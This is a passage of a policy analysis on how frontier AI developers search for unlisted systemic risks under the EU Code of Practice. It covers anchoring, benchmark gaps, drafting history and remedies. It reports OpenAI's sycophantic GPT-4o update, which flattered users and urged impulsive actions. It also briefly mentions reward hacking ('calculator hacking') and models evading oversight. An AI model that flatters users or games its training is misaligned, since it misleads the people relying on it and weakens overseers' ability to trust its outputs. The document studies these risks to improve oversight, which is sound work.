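Checking evidence files would need fewer people than testing models. If 15 developers each submitted two files a year, and two people spent ten days on each file, the work would take 600 person-days a year, or roughly three full-time staff. They would need auditing experience and access to internal records, but not the computing power to run a frontier model. The AI Office could check the files alongside its technical evaluations, and a foresight unit could suggest risks to ask about.

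### How developers describe their compliance

Developers' public accounts contain little that would fit in such a file. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers began, mentions testing before release, outside experts in its Red Teaming Network, published system cards and its two safety frameworks. Its detailed example is cybersecurity, one of the Code's specified risks. OpenAI does not explain there how it looks for other risks.

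OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework goes a little further. It describes a "holistic risk assessment process" that draws on internal research and, where appropriate, on feedback from academics, industry bodies and governments, but it doesn't specify who conducts the search or how long it lasts. It also doesn't list any risks that were considered and rejected, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI considered emotional dependence under the framework.

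OpenAI is more candid about harmful manipulation, one of the specified risks. It writes that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk, and that monitoring after release may often address it better than testing beforehand. This admission helps a regulator see where to ask questions. OpenAI could make a similar statement about the limits of its search for unlisted risks.

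In explaining its support for the Code, Anthropic wrote that companies should be accountable for documenting how they identify, assess and mitigate risks. It singled out catastrophic risks, particularly those from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), an example for a hypothetical developer, provides for identifying risks beyond the four in the Code.

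No developer appears to have published a Model Report summary that describes how it searched for unlisted risks. The Code gives developers little reason to do so. Signatories must publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and these summaries must include the assessment results and safeguards but need not describe how the developer identified risks. A developer could still publish a list of the candidate risks it dropped and its reasons, with sensitive details removed. Helpline staff, users and researchers could then tell it which reasons were wrong.

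## Why searches return to familiar hazards

A developer can search broadly for risks, keep honest records and still end up with much the same list as everyone else. People at OpenAI and Anthropic have found plenty of behaviour that nobody predicted, but the risks that go on to get scenarios, tests and safeguards seem mostly to be ones that somebody had already named and knew how to measure.

The published frameworks fit this description. Stelling and colleagues found that nine of the 12 companies monitored only two to four areas of risk, drawn from the familiar group of weapons, cyberattack, loss of control and manipulation. Most did not explain why they had left others out. Meta's earlier framework allowed for "entirely new risk domains", but the company's newer *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* focuses on chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, all of which other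 developers had already named. A wide search that found no other serious risks would also produce a short list, and outsiders cannot rule this out without seeing which risks each company considered.

Smaller developers often do not search at all. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) examined about 460,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers attach to models on the Hugging Face website. About 64,000 had a section on risks, and 96% of these sections were exact duplicates, mostly because nearly 53,000 cards kept the default template. The remaining cards mostly described technical problems such as bias. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents in the AI Incident Database, but developers and academic researchers paid them relatively little attention. Rao and colleagues think this is because such harms depend on human behaviour,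 which is hard to predict.

### Cohere's exclusion

Cohere is the clearest example of a developer that kept to what it could measure. Its February 2025 framework focuses on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today" (Cohere, 2025). Cohere described how other companies set thresholds for dangers such as nuclear weapons, autonomy and self-replication, but declined to do the same because, it argued, research on these dangers often lacked clear theories of how harm would occur. Studies of biological risk, for example, looked at access to information but ignored the later steps an attacker would need to take, and Cohere said they did not systematically compare language models with the internet.

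These were fair criticisms of the research at the time, but they don't justify the exclusion, because weak studies leave the size of a risk uncertain and don't show that it is small. Cohere also seems to have made the opposite mistake of treating extensive research as evidence that a harm is likely. It rated the likelihood of discrimination in one hiring example as high because "there is a large body of research on this potential harm", but a large literature mainly shows that many people have studied the harm.

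Cohere considered a new model safe to launch if tests showed no significant regression from earlier versions. A harm that no test covers cannot show up as a regression, so this rule also focuses attention on harms that people already measure.

### Anchoring on a list

Several mechanisms could produce this pattern, and they call for different remedies. One is that people who see a list of problems underestimate what is missing from it. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which students saw a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel, ignition, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Some students saw a version without three of the six. All the students estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch.

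Students who noticed the gaps should have moved the missing branches' share into "other", but the students assigned most of it to the branches they could see. The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

| Who took part | Missing branches | What "other" should have got | What it got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
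| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics gave "other" about half of what they should have, and the students about a third. Only 29 mechanics took part, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* similarly reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still did not fully adjust for what was missing. In another of the original studies, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

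The layout of a list can also affect how important each risk seems. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (reprinted 2012) found that a cause seemed more important when the researchers split it into two branches. A safety framework that divides weapons risks into four types and puts everything else under "other" could likewise make weapons risks seem more important. Ziosi and colleagues repeat others' warning that taxonomies of AI risk can give a misleading sense of completeness.

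Participants in these experiments were asked to divide up probabilities, not to search for missing causes, so a team asked to search might do better. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations for the mistake: availability, ambiguity and credibility. In a search for AI risks, people might not think of the missing hazards, might be unsure which heading they belong under, or might trust the list to include everything important. A warning that the list is incomplete could correct misplaced trust, but it would not help anyone think of a hazard.

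A developer could test for anchoring among its own staff by showing half of them the Code's four specified risks before they suggest hazards, and giving the other half only a description of the model. If the half who saw the list suggested fewer hazards outside it, the list would be narrowing the search.

Searches by AI systems may have the same problem. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes models that, when given a narrow task, leave out safety-critical signals they would otherwise report. An AI judge given a list of 30 behaviours to score might similarly miss a behaviour that isn't on the list.

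### Testers, tests and thresholds

Developers tend to recruit specialists in dangers they have already identified, such as virologists and security engineers. These specialists mostly find problems in their own fields, which gives managers a reason to hire more of them. A developer could test how much this matters by giving a security engineer, a nurse and a debt adviser the same model for two weeks. If all three reported similar kinds of hazard, recruitment would not explain why searches return to familiar ones.

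The available tests also influence which hazards get attention. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the model capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, replicate itself or develop AI on its own.

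The largest developers do test for loss of control, using their own methods, such as automated audits. But public benchmarks are the cheapest tests to run and the easiest to compare. *AILuminate* (2025), which introduces a safety benchmark, acknowledges that the benchmark tests only the hazards in its own standard. A good score on it gives no assurance about other hazards.

Searches are especially likely to miss gradual harms. According to *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), assessments underestimate harms that build up over a history of use because they favour vivid catastrophes and single outputs. The paper calls this "trajectory neglect". It argues that a sample of acceptable answers cannot show that a model is safe for sustained use, but does not claim that gradual harms are worse than others. The companion chatbot, for example, could send a lonely user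 a thousand kind replies that would each pass a test but together make him dependent.

The best evidence that the available tests limit a search for risks would come from how developers respond to a new test. If someone published a convincing test for emotional dependence and five developers began assessing that risk within months, without new evidence of its severity, the lack of a test had probably kept them from assessing it sooner.

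Rules that require measurable thresholds also push developers toward familiar hazards. Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is measurable and meets other criteria, although the Code lets signatories use something other than capability tiers for the risks they identify themselves. A supervisor could compare the risks a developer considered with those on its final list. If the developer excluded risks without a metric more often than equally severe risks with one, and never used the Code's exception, the thresholds would be the likely cause.

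### The cost of finding a risk

Each systemic risk that a signatory identifies brings more work and may lead to safeguards or a delayed release. If someone later gets hurt, a written record could help show that the company knew about the danger. If nobody identifies the risk, the company avoids these burdens until the risk causes harm.

This incentive can affect even honest staff, who may ask for stronger evidence of a risk that would delay the release than of one that would not. The incentive has limits, since failing to look for risks can itself be negligent.

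This mechanism would leave traces in internal records. The strongest sign would be a list of candidate risks that got shorter after managers or lawyers reviewed it, with the expensive risks removed despite no new evidence about them. Another sign would be if outside testers with the same access as staff repeatedly found expensive risks that were not on the company's list.

### The sycophancy episode

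In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

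The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. In one of them, the model was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. But some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its change in tone and style. OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but none of its tests before release tracked it. OpenAI researchers were also studying emotional reliance, but their work was not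 yet part of the release process.

OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions, and completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it saw that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI later described the decision to launch as "the wrong call".

OpenAI therefore knew that sycophancy was a risk but did not test for it. The A/B tests were misleading, because people tend to say they like a model that flatters them. Anchoring may also have contributed, since testers are less likely to name a problem that is not on their list. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that fear of liability affected the decision, though a company would be unlikely to publish such evidence.

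The decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. The AI newsletter Interconnects points out that strange models are common during development and that relying on qualitative judgements "feels risky" when the other scores look fine. A company that cancelled a release whenever a tester felt uneasy might never release anything. But OpenAI could have delayed the update for a week and asked the testers to work out what bothered them.

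OpenAI has since committed to treating problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even if they are hard to quantify and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These sensible changes also show that a hazard tends to get onto the list after an embarrassing incident and with a metric attached. Slovic and colleagues cite a similar pattern among flood plain managers, who tended to prepare for floods no bigger than those they had recently experienced.

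### When a narrow focus makes sense

Concentrating on a few hazards may be the right choice. A pathogen or an AI system outside human control could kill millions of people, and nobody could reverse the damage. OpenAI, by contrast, reversed the sycophantic update within days. It is reasonable to do most of the advance work on irreversible harms and to learn about the others from real use. Few people are qualified to study the worst dangers, and moving any of them to an open-ended search leaves fewer to do that work.

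Speculation about remote dangers can also do harm. Slovic and colleagues describe genetic engineers who publicly raised hypothetical risks from their own research. People first praised them as responsible, but then the scariest scenarios got the most publicity, and the scientists soon regretted speaking out.

The Code's short list was also partly a deliberate choice. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension during the drafting over whether to focus on extreme risks or give equal weight to others, such as risks to fundamental rights. The four specified risks mostly reflect the narrower view, but the drafters knew about the alternative.

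This is a strong case for spending most of the money on named hazards, but not for spending almost nothing on the rest. Suppose the named hazards matter 20 times as much as all the unlisted ones together, but get 100 times as many staff. If the value of one more person falls in proportion to the size of the team, the next person hired would do five times as much good looking for unlisted risks. The numbers are invented, and an open-ended search may be harder to do well, but even a large difference in importance can be smaller than the difference in staffing. A developer also can't assume that a risk nobody has described is reversible.

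### Telling focus from drift

A developer that has chosen its focus carefully should behave differently from one that has drifted towards whatever is familiar:

| What to examine | Rational focus | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for leaving a risk out | They compare severity and likelihood | There are none, or they concern only the lack of methods |
| A grave risk that nobody can measure | The developer pays for research on how to measure it | The developer drops it |
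| New evidence that a neglected harm is severe | The developer reconsiders its list | The list changes only after a scandal or a new test |
| Companies with different products | Their lists differ in ways that fit the products | Their lists are much the same |

The public evidence is mixed. Cohere sells to businesses, and it noted that the same models would have a different risk profile in a consumer chatbot. That is a good reason for it to worry less about emotional dependence, but it left out self-replication for a methodological reason. OpenAI's Research Categories are what one would expect if it took hard-to-measure risks seriously. But its framework no longer includes a workstream for unknown risks, although OpenAI once called its list "almost certainly not exhaustive", as Stelling and colleagues point out.

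Developers therefore appear to have chosen the hazards they study largely for good reasons. They have mostly not explained why they neglect other hazards, and that neglect seems more unplanned than deliberate.

### Remedies

A separate budget would stop urgent work on named risks from using up the time for an open-ended search. It should also pay for early research on anything the search finds, because a new risk has no test and will otherwise get less funding than risks that have one. A team with its own budget may exaggerate small findings to justify its existence, so managers should accept a report that it found nothing serious. The next revision of a framework can also quietly remove the budget, as happened with OpenAI's workstream. Publishing the amount would at least make a cut visible.

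Outsiders with no stake in the release have less reason to overlook a risk that would be expensive to address. But a consultant who hopes for another contract has a stake, and a biosecurity specialist may have an interest in finding biological risks. The developer should pay outsiders the same whatever they find, choose some from unrelated fields and let them publish. It also needs to ask them the right question. The users in OpenAI's A/B tests were outsiders, but the tests mainly measured whether they liked the model. It would have been better to ask whether they would want a vulnerable friend to use it.

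In blind generation, each person writes down possible hazards before seeing any list, and the team reads the catalogues afterwards. This remedy addresses anchoring directly and takes the least effort, perhaps an afternoon for the writing. It will work less well with AI safety specialists, who know the usual list by heart, so the developer should include people who have never read a safety framework. It would also do little about the other mechanisms. For example, a team can think of a new hazard and then drop it because nobody knows how to test for it.

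Protecting people who report risks matters most when a finding would be expensive. The version of Anthropic's policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed let staff report anonymously, promised to protect them from retaliation and gave them a route to the board. But these provisions covered failures to comply with the policy. An employee who notices an unlisted risk may have no breach to report, so the protection should extend to any serious safety concern. Developers can also ask staff about risks directly. NVIDIA's framework includes interviews with engineers about early warning signs, and under xAI's, the company may survey employees about important developments they expect in AI.

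Protection would probably not have prevented the sycophantic update, because the testers did speak up and OpenAI launched it anyway. A developer also needs a rule for how to respond when testers raise concerns. For example, if two experienced testers independently say that something is wrong, the company could hold the release for a week while someone not responsible for the launch date investigates.

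## Arguments for and against the duty

These remedies all take money and time, which raises the question of whether the duty is worth having. The Code's drafters and the groups lobbying them debated this from November 2024 to July 2025, mostly while arguing about which risks belonged on the list.

### How the drafts treated unlisted risks

The independent experts who chaired the drafting published three drafts before the final text.

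| Version | Listed risks | Risks outside the list |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | Signatories may identify them |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | Signatories must consider certain broad types |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Signatories must select those they can reasonably foresee, if the risks are specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Final text, July 2025 | Four | Signatories must follow a structured process to identify them |

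*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) listed early versions of the four risks in the final code, plus automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. Signatories did not have to look for risks beyond this list. The chairs had not yet decided how the list should grow, and asked readers what makes a risk systemic and which risks to add.

The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* merged automated research into "loss of human oversight". It also gave the criteria used to choose its list of risks, and encouraged signatories to use the same criteria to look for others. Some of these criteria were badly suited to that purpose, because a risk that nobody had described would fail them. "Coverage" meant that major international frameworks already recognised the risk, and "established practice" meant that somebody had already shown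 how to assess aspects of it.

The chairs removed these two criteria from the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025), along with discrimination as a listed risk. Signatories now had to select any other systemic risk that met the two conditions in the table. But they only had to consult the appendix of other risk types "as appropriate", and its title described them as "for potential consideration". Each draft had shortened the list, while the wording on other risks had changed from a permission to a conditional obligation.

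### The dispute over fundamental rights

The third draft angered many of the people who had wanted a broad list. The chairs said that some of the risks they had removed were serious, but that other parts of the AI Act or other EU laws dealt with them better.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, examined those laws one by one in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). The Digital Services Act, for example, requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, so it would cover a model developer only if the developer also ran such a service. The AI Act's rules on high-risk systems apply to the company that builds the system, and that company usually cannot redesign the model inside it. This reply is convincing for harms that originate in the model.

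A group including the Ada Lovelace Institute and the 5Rights Foundation complained in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) that the chairs had replaced "risk investigation and discovery" with "an optional risk selection process". CAIDP, a policy group that took part in three of the working groups, also objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights had become optional. Current and former lawmakers, including negotiators of the AI Act, also wrote to the Commission. They feared that voluntary tests could let AI companies with extreme political positions distort European elections (Fortune, 2025). Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, wanted developers to assess these risks "without a complex maze of additional narrowing criteria" (DutchNews, *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations*, 2025).

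The critics' word "optional" was an exaggeration, because a developer had to select any qualifying risk it foresaw. But their criticism had merit, because the developer judged for itself what it could foresee, and it would foresee very little if it had not looked. CDT also pointed out that external assessors had to examine only the risks the developer had selected, so nobody had to check whether it had missed any.

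The final text partly met these complaints by requiring a search. *GPAI Code of Practice*, by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that contributed to the drafting, welcomes the Code's decision to stop treating fundamental rights as secondary. This is a little generous, since none of the four specified risks is primarily about rights, and other risks must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. ALLAI also objects that the chairs held several closed workshops with developers in the final stages, and that the result relies heavily on companies' existing practices.

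Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that members had secured important provisions on fundamental rights. But he and four colleagues alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute changes that weakened risk assessment.

### The case for the duty

The argument for requiring developers to search has four premises:

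1. Lists of risks lag behind what models can do.
2. Developers see their models before anyone else does.
3. A deliberate search finds risks that people would otherwise discover later.
4. Discovering them later costs more.

The Code's own list is a good test of the first premise. In their statement on the final text, the chairs cited OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models. Fourteen months later, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The chairs had recommended reviewing the Code about every two years, so the first review would be in mid-2027.

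A defender of lists could reply that broad headings stay relevant for a long time. The break-in at Hugging Face and the weaknesses in cryptography fit under headings that were already in the first draft. This is a good reply for the worst kinds of catastrophe, which people have thought about for years. It is weaker for new routes to those catastrophes, and it doesn't help with harms such as emotional dependence that fall outside all four headings. The chairs also proposed emergency updates to the Code, but only for "very rare and exceptional cases", and somebody would have to notice the danger first.

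The second premise is true of models but less true of their effects. Critics of the third draft had to answer the argument that companies that build finished products should deal with risks to fundamental rights, because those risks arise more clearly in products than in models. This argument has some merit, since a helpline volunteer may learn about a surge in calls before the developer does, and an employer may be the first to see that a recruitment tool rejects good candidates.

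However, developers can see some harms more easily than outsiders can. CDT cites research suggesting that larger models can be better at processing African-American English yet more biased against it. A company that trains models of several sizes can compare them and notice this trend, but an employer that buys a product built on one of them cannot. The developer is therefore the right party to look for new abilities and tendencies, but it needs outsiders' help to work out how these will affect people.

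There is less evidence for the third premise. Searches have found problems, such as the training tasks that rewarded Anthropic's models for guessing passwords. But people also find problems through ordinary use, and some of the evidence for searching comes from hindsight. For example, OpenAI's researchers showed that an audit before release would have caught "calculator hacking", but they ran that test after the model's release. Nobody appears to have compared developers that have a duty to search with similar developers that do not. Outsiders would struggle to make that comparison now because they rarely see Model Reports.

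The best reason to think a duty would help is that voluntary searches can lapse, as OpenAI's workstream for unknown risks seems to have done. A legal duty would at least require a company to explain why it had stopped searching. A benefit is therefore plausible, but its size is unknown.

The sycophancy episode suggests an objection to the fourth premise. OpenAI reversed the update within days, so a company could argue that it is more efficient to release a model, watch for problems and fix them. This works only while the developer controls the model. A developer that has published the model's parameters cannot recall the copies people have downloaded. Even a quick reversal does not help someone who has already acted on bad advice.

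A rough calculation suggests that the search can be worthwhile even if it has only a small chance of preventing a serious loss. Suppose six people work on it for eight weeks, at a total cost of €1 million including computing and outside testers. If discovering a serious risk late would cost society €100 million, the search is worth its cost if it has more than a 1% chance of preventing that loss. These figures are invented, and they leave out the cost of false alarms. Delaying a major release by a month over a risk that turns out to be trivial could cost the company far more than €1 million. The value of the duty may therefore depend more on how developers handle doubtful findings than on how much they spend on the search.

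### The case against it

Industry mainly complained that the Code was burdensome and created legal uncertainty. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, warned that developers might not adhere to the Code unless the chairs substantially improved the second draft. Industry bodies still objected to "burdensome" external risk assessments after the third draft, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) described the final Code as a "disproportionate burden". When Meta declined to sign, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code introduced "a number of legal uncertainties" and measures that went far beyond the AI Act (Kroet, 2025).

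Kaplan's criticism can easily be applied to the duty to search for unlisted risks, although the quoted remarks are not specifically about that duty. A company can normally read a rule and work out what it has to do, but under this duty it could face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover over a risk that the regulator could not have described in advance.

But much of this uncertainty comes from the AI Act. Article 55 requires developers of these models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", whether or not they sign the Code. Meta still has this obligation after refusing to sign, but it gave up the most detailed explanation of how to meet it. The European Commission says signing brings greater legal certainty, and ALLAI expects companies that don't sign to face more scrutiny and paperwork. If the duty requires effort rather than results, as seems likely, a signatory can also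 defend itself by showing how it searched for risks.

A closed list of risks would not have ended the legal uncertainty. The lawmakers who objected to the third draft also complained of it, but because they thought the Code covered less than the Act. Meta's objection still holds in one respect, since the Code doesn't specify how much searching for risks is enough. The AI Office could fix much of that with guidance.

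The drafting history supports the objection that the duty rewards paperwork. The second draft proposed performance indicators, including one with a target of defining an unacceptable level for 100% of the risks a developer identified. This favoured finding fewer risks, because a developer with a shorter list could meet the target with less work. The chairs removed all such indicators from the third draft, explaining that several were vulnerable to "specification gaming" (meeting a target without achieving its purpose).

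This experience is a reason not to judge a search by simple numbers. Inspectors could use the harder tests described earlier, such as planted hazards, but these need skilled staff. A cheaper improvement, which follows from CDT's complaint about external assessors, is for developers to ask those assessors to review a sample of the risks the developers dropped as well as the ones they kept. Inspecting the search would make the paperwork objection much weaker, though it is otherwise strong.

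Critics also worry that an open-ended duty takes effort away from the gravest risks. The chairs shared some of this concern, and said they had "sharpened" the list in the third draft to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. But Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, a response to the first draft, warned of almost the opposite problem, that putting heavy resources into the listed categories would leave too few for systemic risks better supported by recent evidence. Both sides wanted to protect the most important work but disagreed about what it was, so the objection can justify a short list only if people already agree on which risks are gravest.

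The search is also a small part of the work, most of which comes after a signatory has identified a systemic risk. Developers will need to rely on the Code's principle of proportionality if they want to search widely without overloading their specialists.

The last objection is about who should decide what threatens society. ALLAI argues that commercial companies should not determine which risks to democracy and the social fabric are acceptable. In the second draft, the AI Office noted that the list of risks and some of the criteria might belong in its own guidelines, because every developer, including those that do not sign the Code, has to interpret "systemic risk" in the same way.

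ALLAI's argument is more persuasive about deciding which risks are acceptable than about identifying them. A developer can discover that its model makes lonely people dependent on it, even if it has no right to decide how much dependence society should tolerate. Public bodies have a better claim to make that decision, but they seldom see unreleased models early enough to discover the problem. A public body should probably take the lead on concentration of power, however, because a company would have to investigate its own leaders.

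### Other ways to design the duty

Several developers could search for risks together. Much of the information needed for a search does not depend on any one model, so ten companies have little reason to each read the same literature and interview the same helpline staff. The Code encourages this kind of cooperation in a recital that mentions sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and it already lets signatories use joint forecasts when they estimate how soon their models will reach higher risk tiers.

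Suppose each of ten developers would spend 48 person-weeks on a search, 30 of them on this general work. Separately, they would spend 480 person-weeks in total. If they did the general work once and the rest individually, they would spend 210, but they would all share the same blind spots. Having two groups do the general work independently would reduce this problem by letting the developers compare the groups' findings, and would raise the total to only 240.

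A shared search for risks is a good replacement for part of each developer's work, and would help smaller companies most. Developers would still have to examine their own models, since none will want to show competitors an unreleased one, and they would need legal advice on what competitors may discuss.

A second option is for a public body to add risks to the list, so that developers know exactly what to assess. The foresight unit that the chairs wanted in the AI Office would suit this role. They suggested staffing it with people with a strong record of technical work on frontier AI, because the Office's existing staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. The unit could use every signatory's Model Reports and might spot a pattern that no single company could see.

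Such a unit would often learn of a risk only after a developer had reported it, so it would work poorly if developers stopped searching. A public list can also shrink under pressure. Discrimination was on the Code's list in December 2024 but had been removed by March 2025, and Benifei suggested to Fortune that the political climate might have contributed to the weakening of the Code. Formal changes to the list would also be slow, because the third draft planned for signatories to sign any update.

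Under the existing text, the AI Office can avoid some of this delay by publishing a warning, which signatories must consider, and then asking each signatory what it concluded. Developers would still search for risks themselves, and they would get a clear prompt when the Office noticed something they had missed.

The third option is to limit the duty to severe harm, much as California does. This would give companies more certainty and keep their attention on the worst outcomes, but it would exclude many of the risks that civil society groups fought to include. As with proportionality, it would also be difficult to apply in practice, because nobody knows how severe a risk is before finding it. A developer that looked only for catastrophes might notice that its chatbot discouraged users from seeing friends, decide that this was not catastrophic, and never learn how many people it affected.

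It makes more sense to apply a severity limit after the search than before it. The developer would search widely, spend a few days estimating how severe each newly found risk could be, and run the full set of evaluations only on those that might be severe. Uncertain cases should also get the full evaluations. The chairs took this position in the first draft, proposing stricter measures for "uncertain risks of severe harm" as well as for risks already known to be significant.
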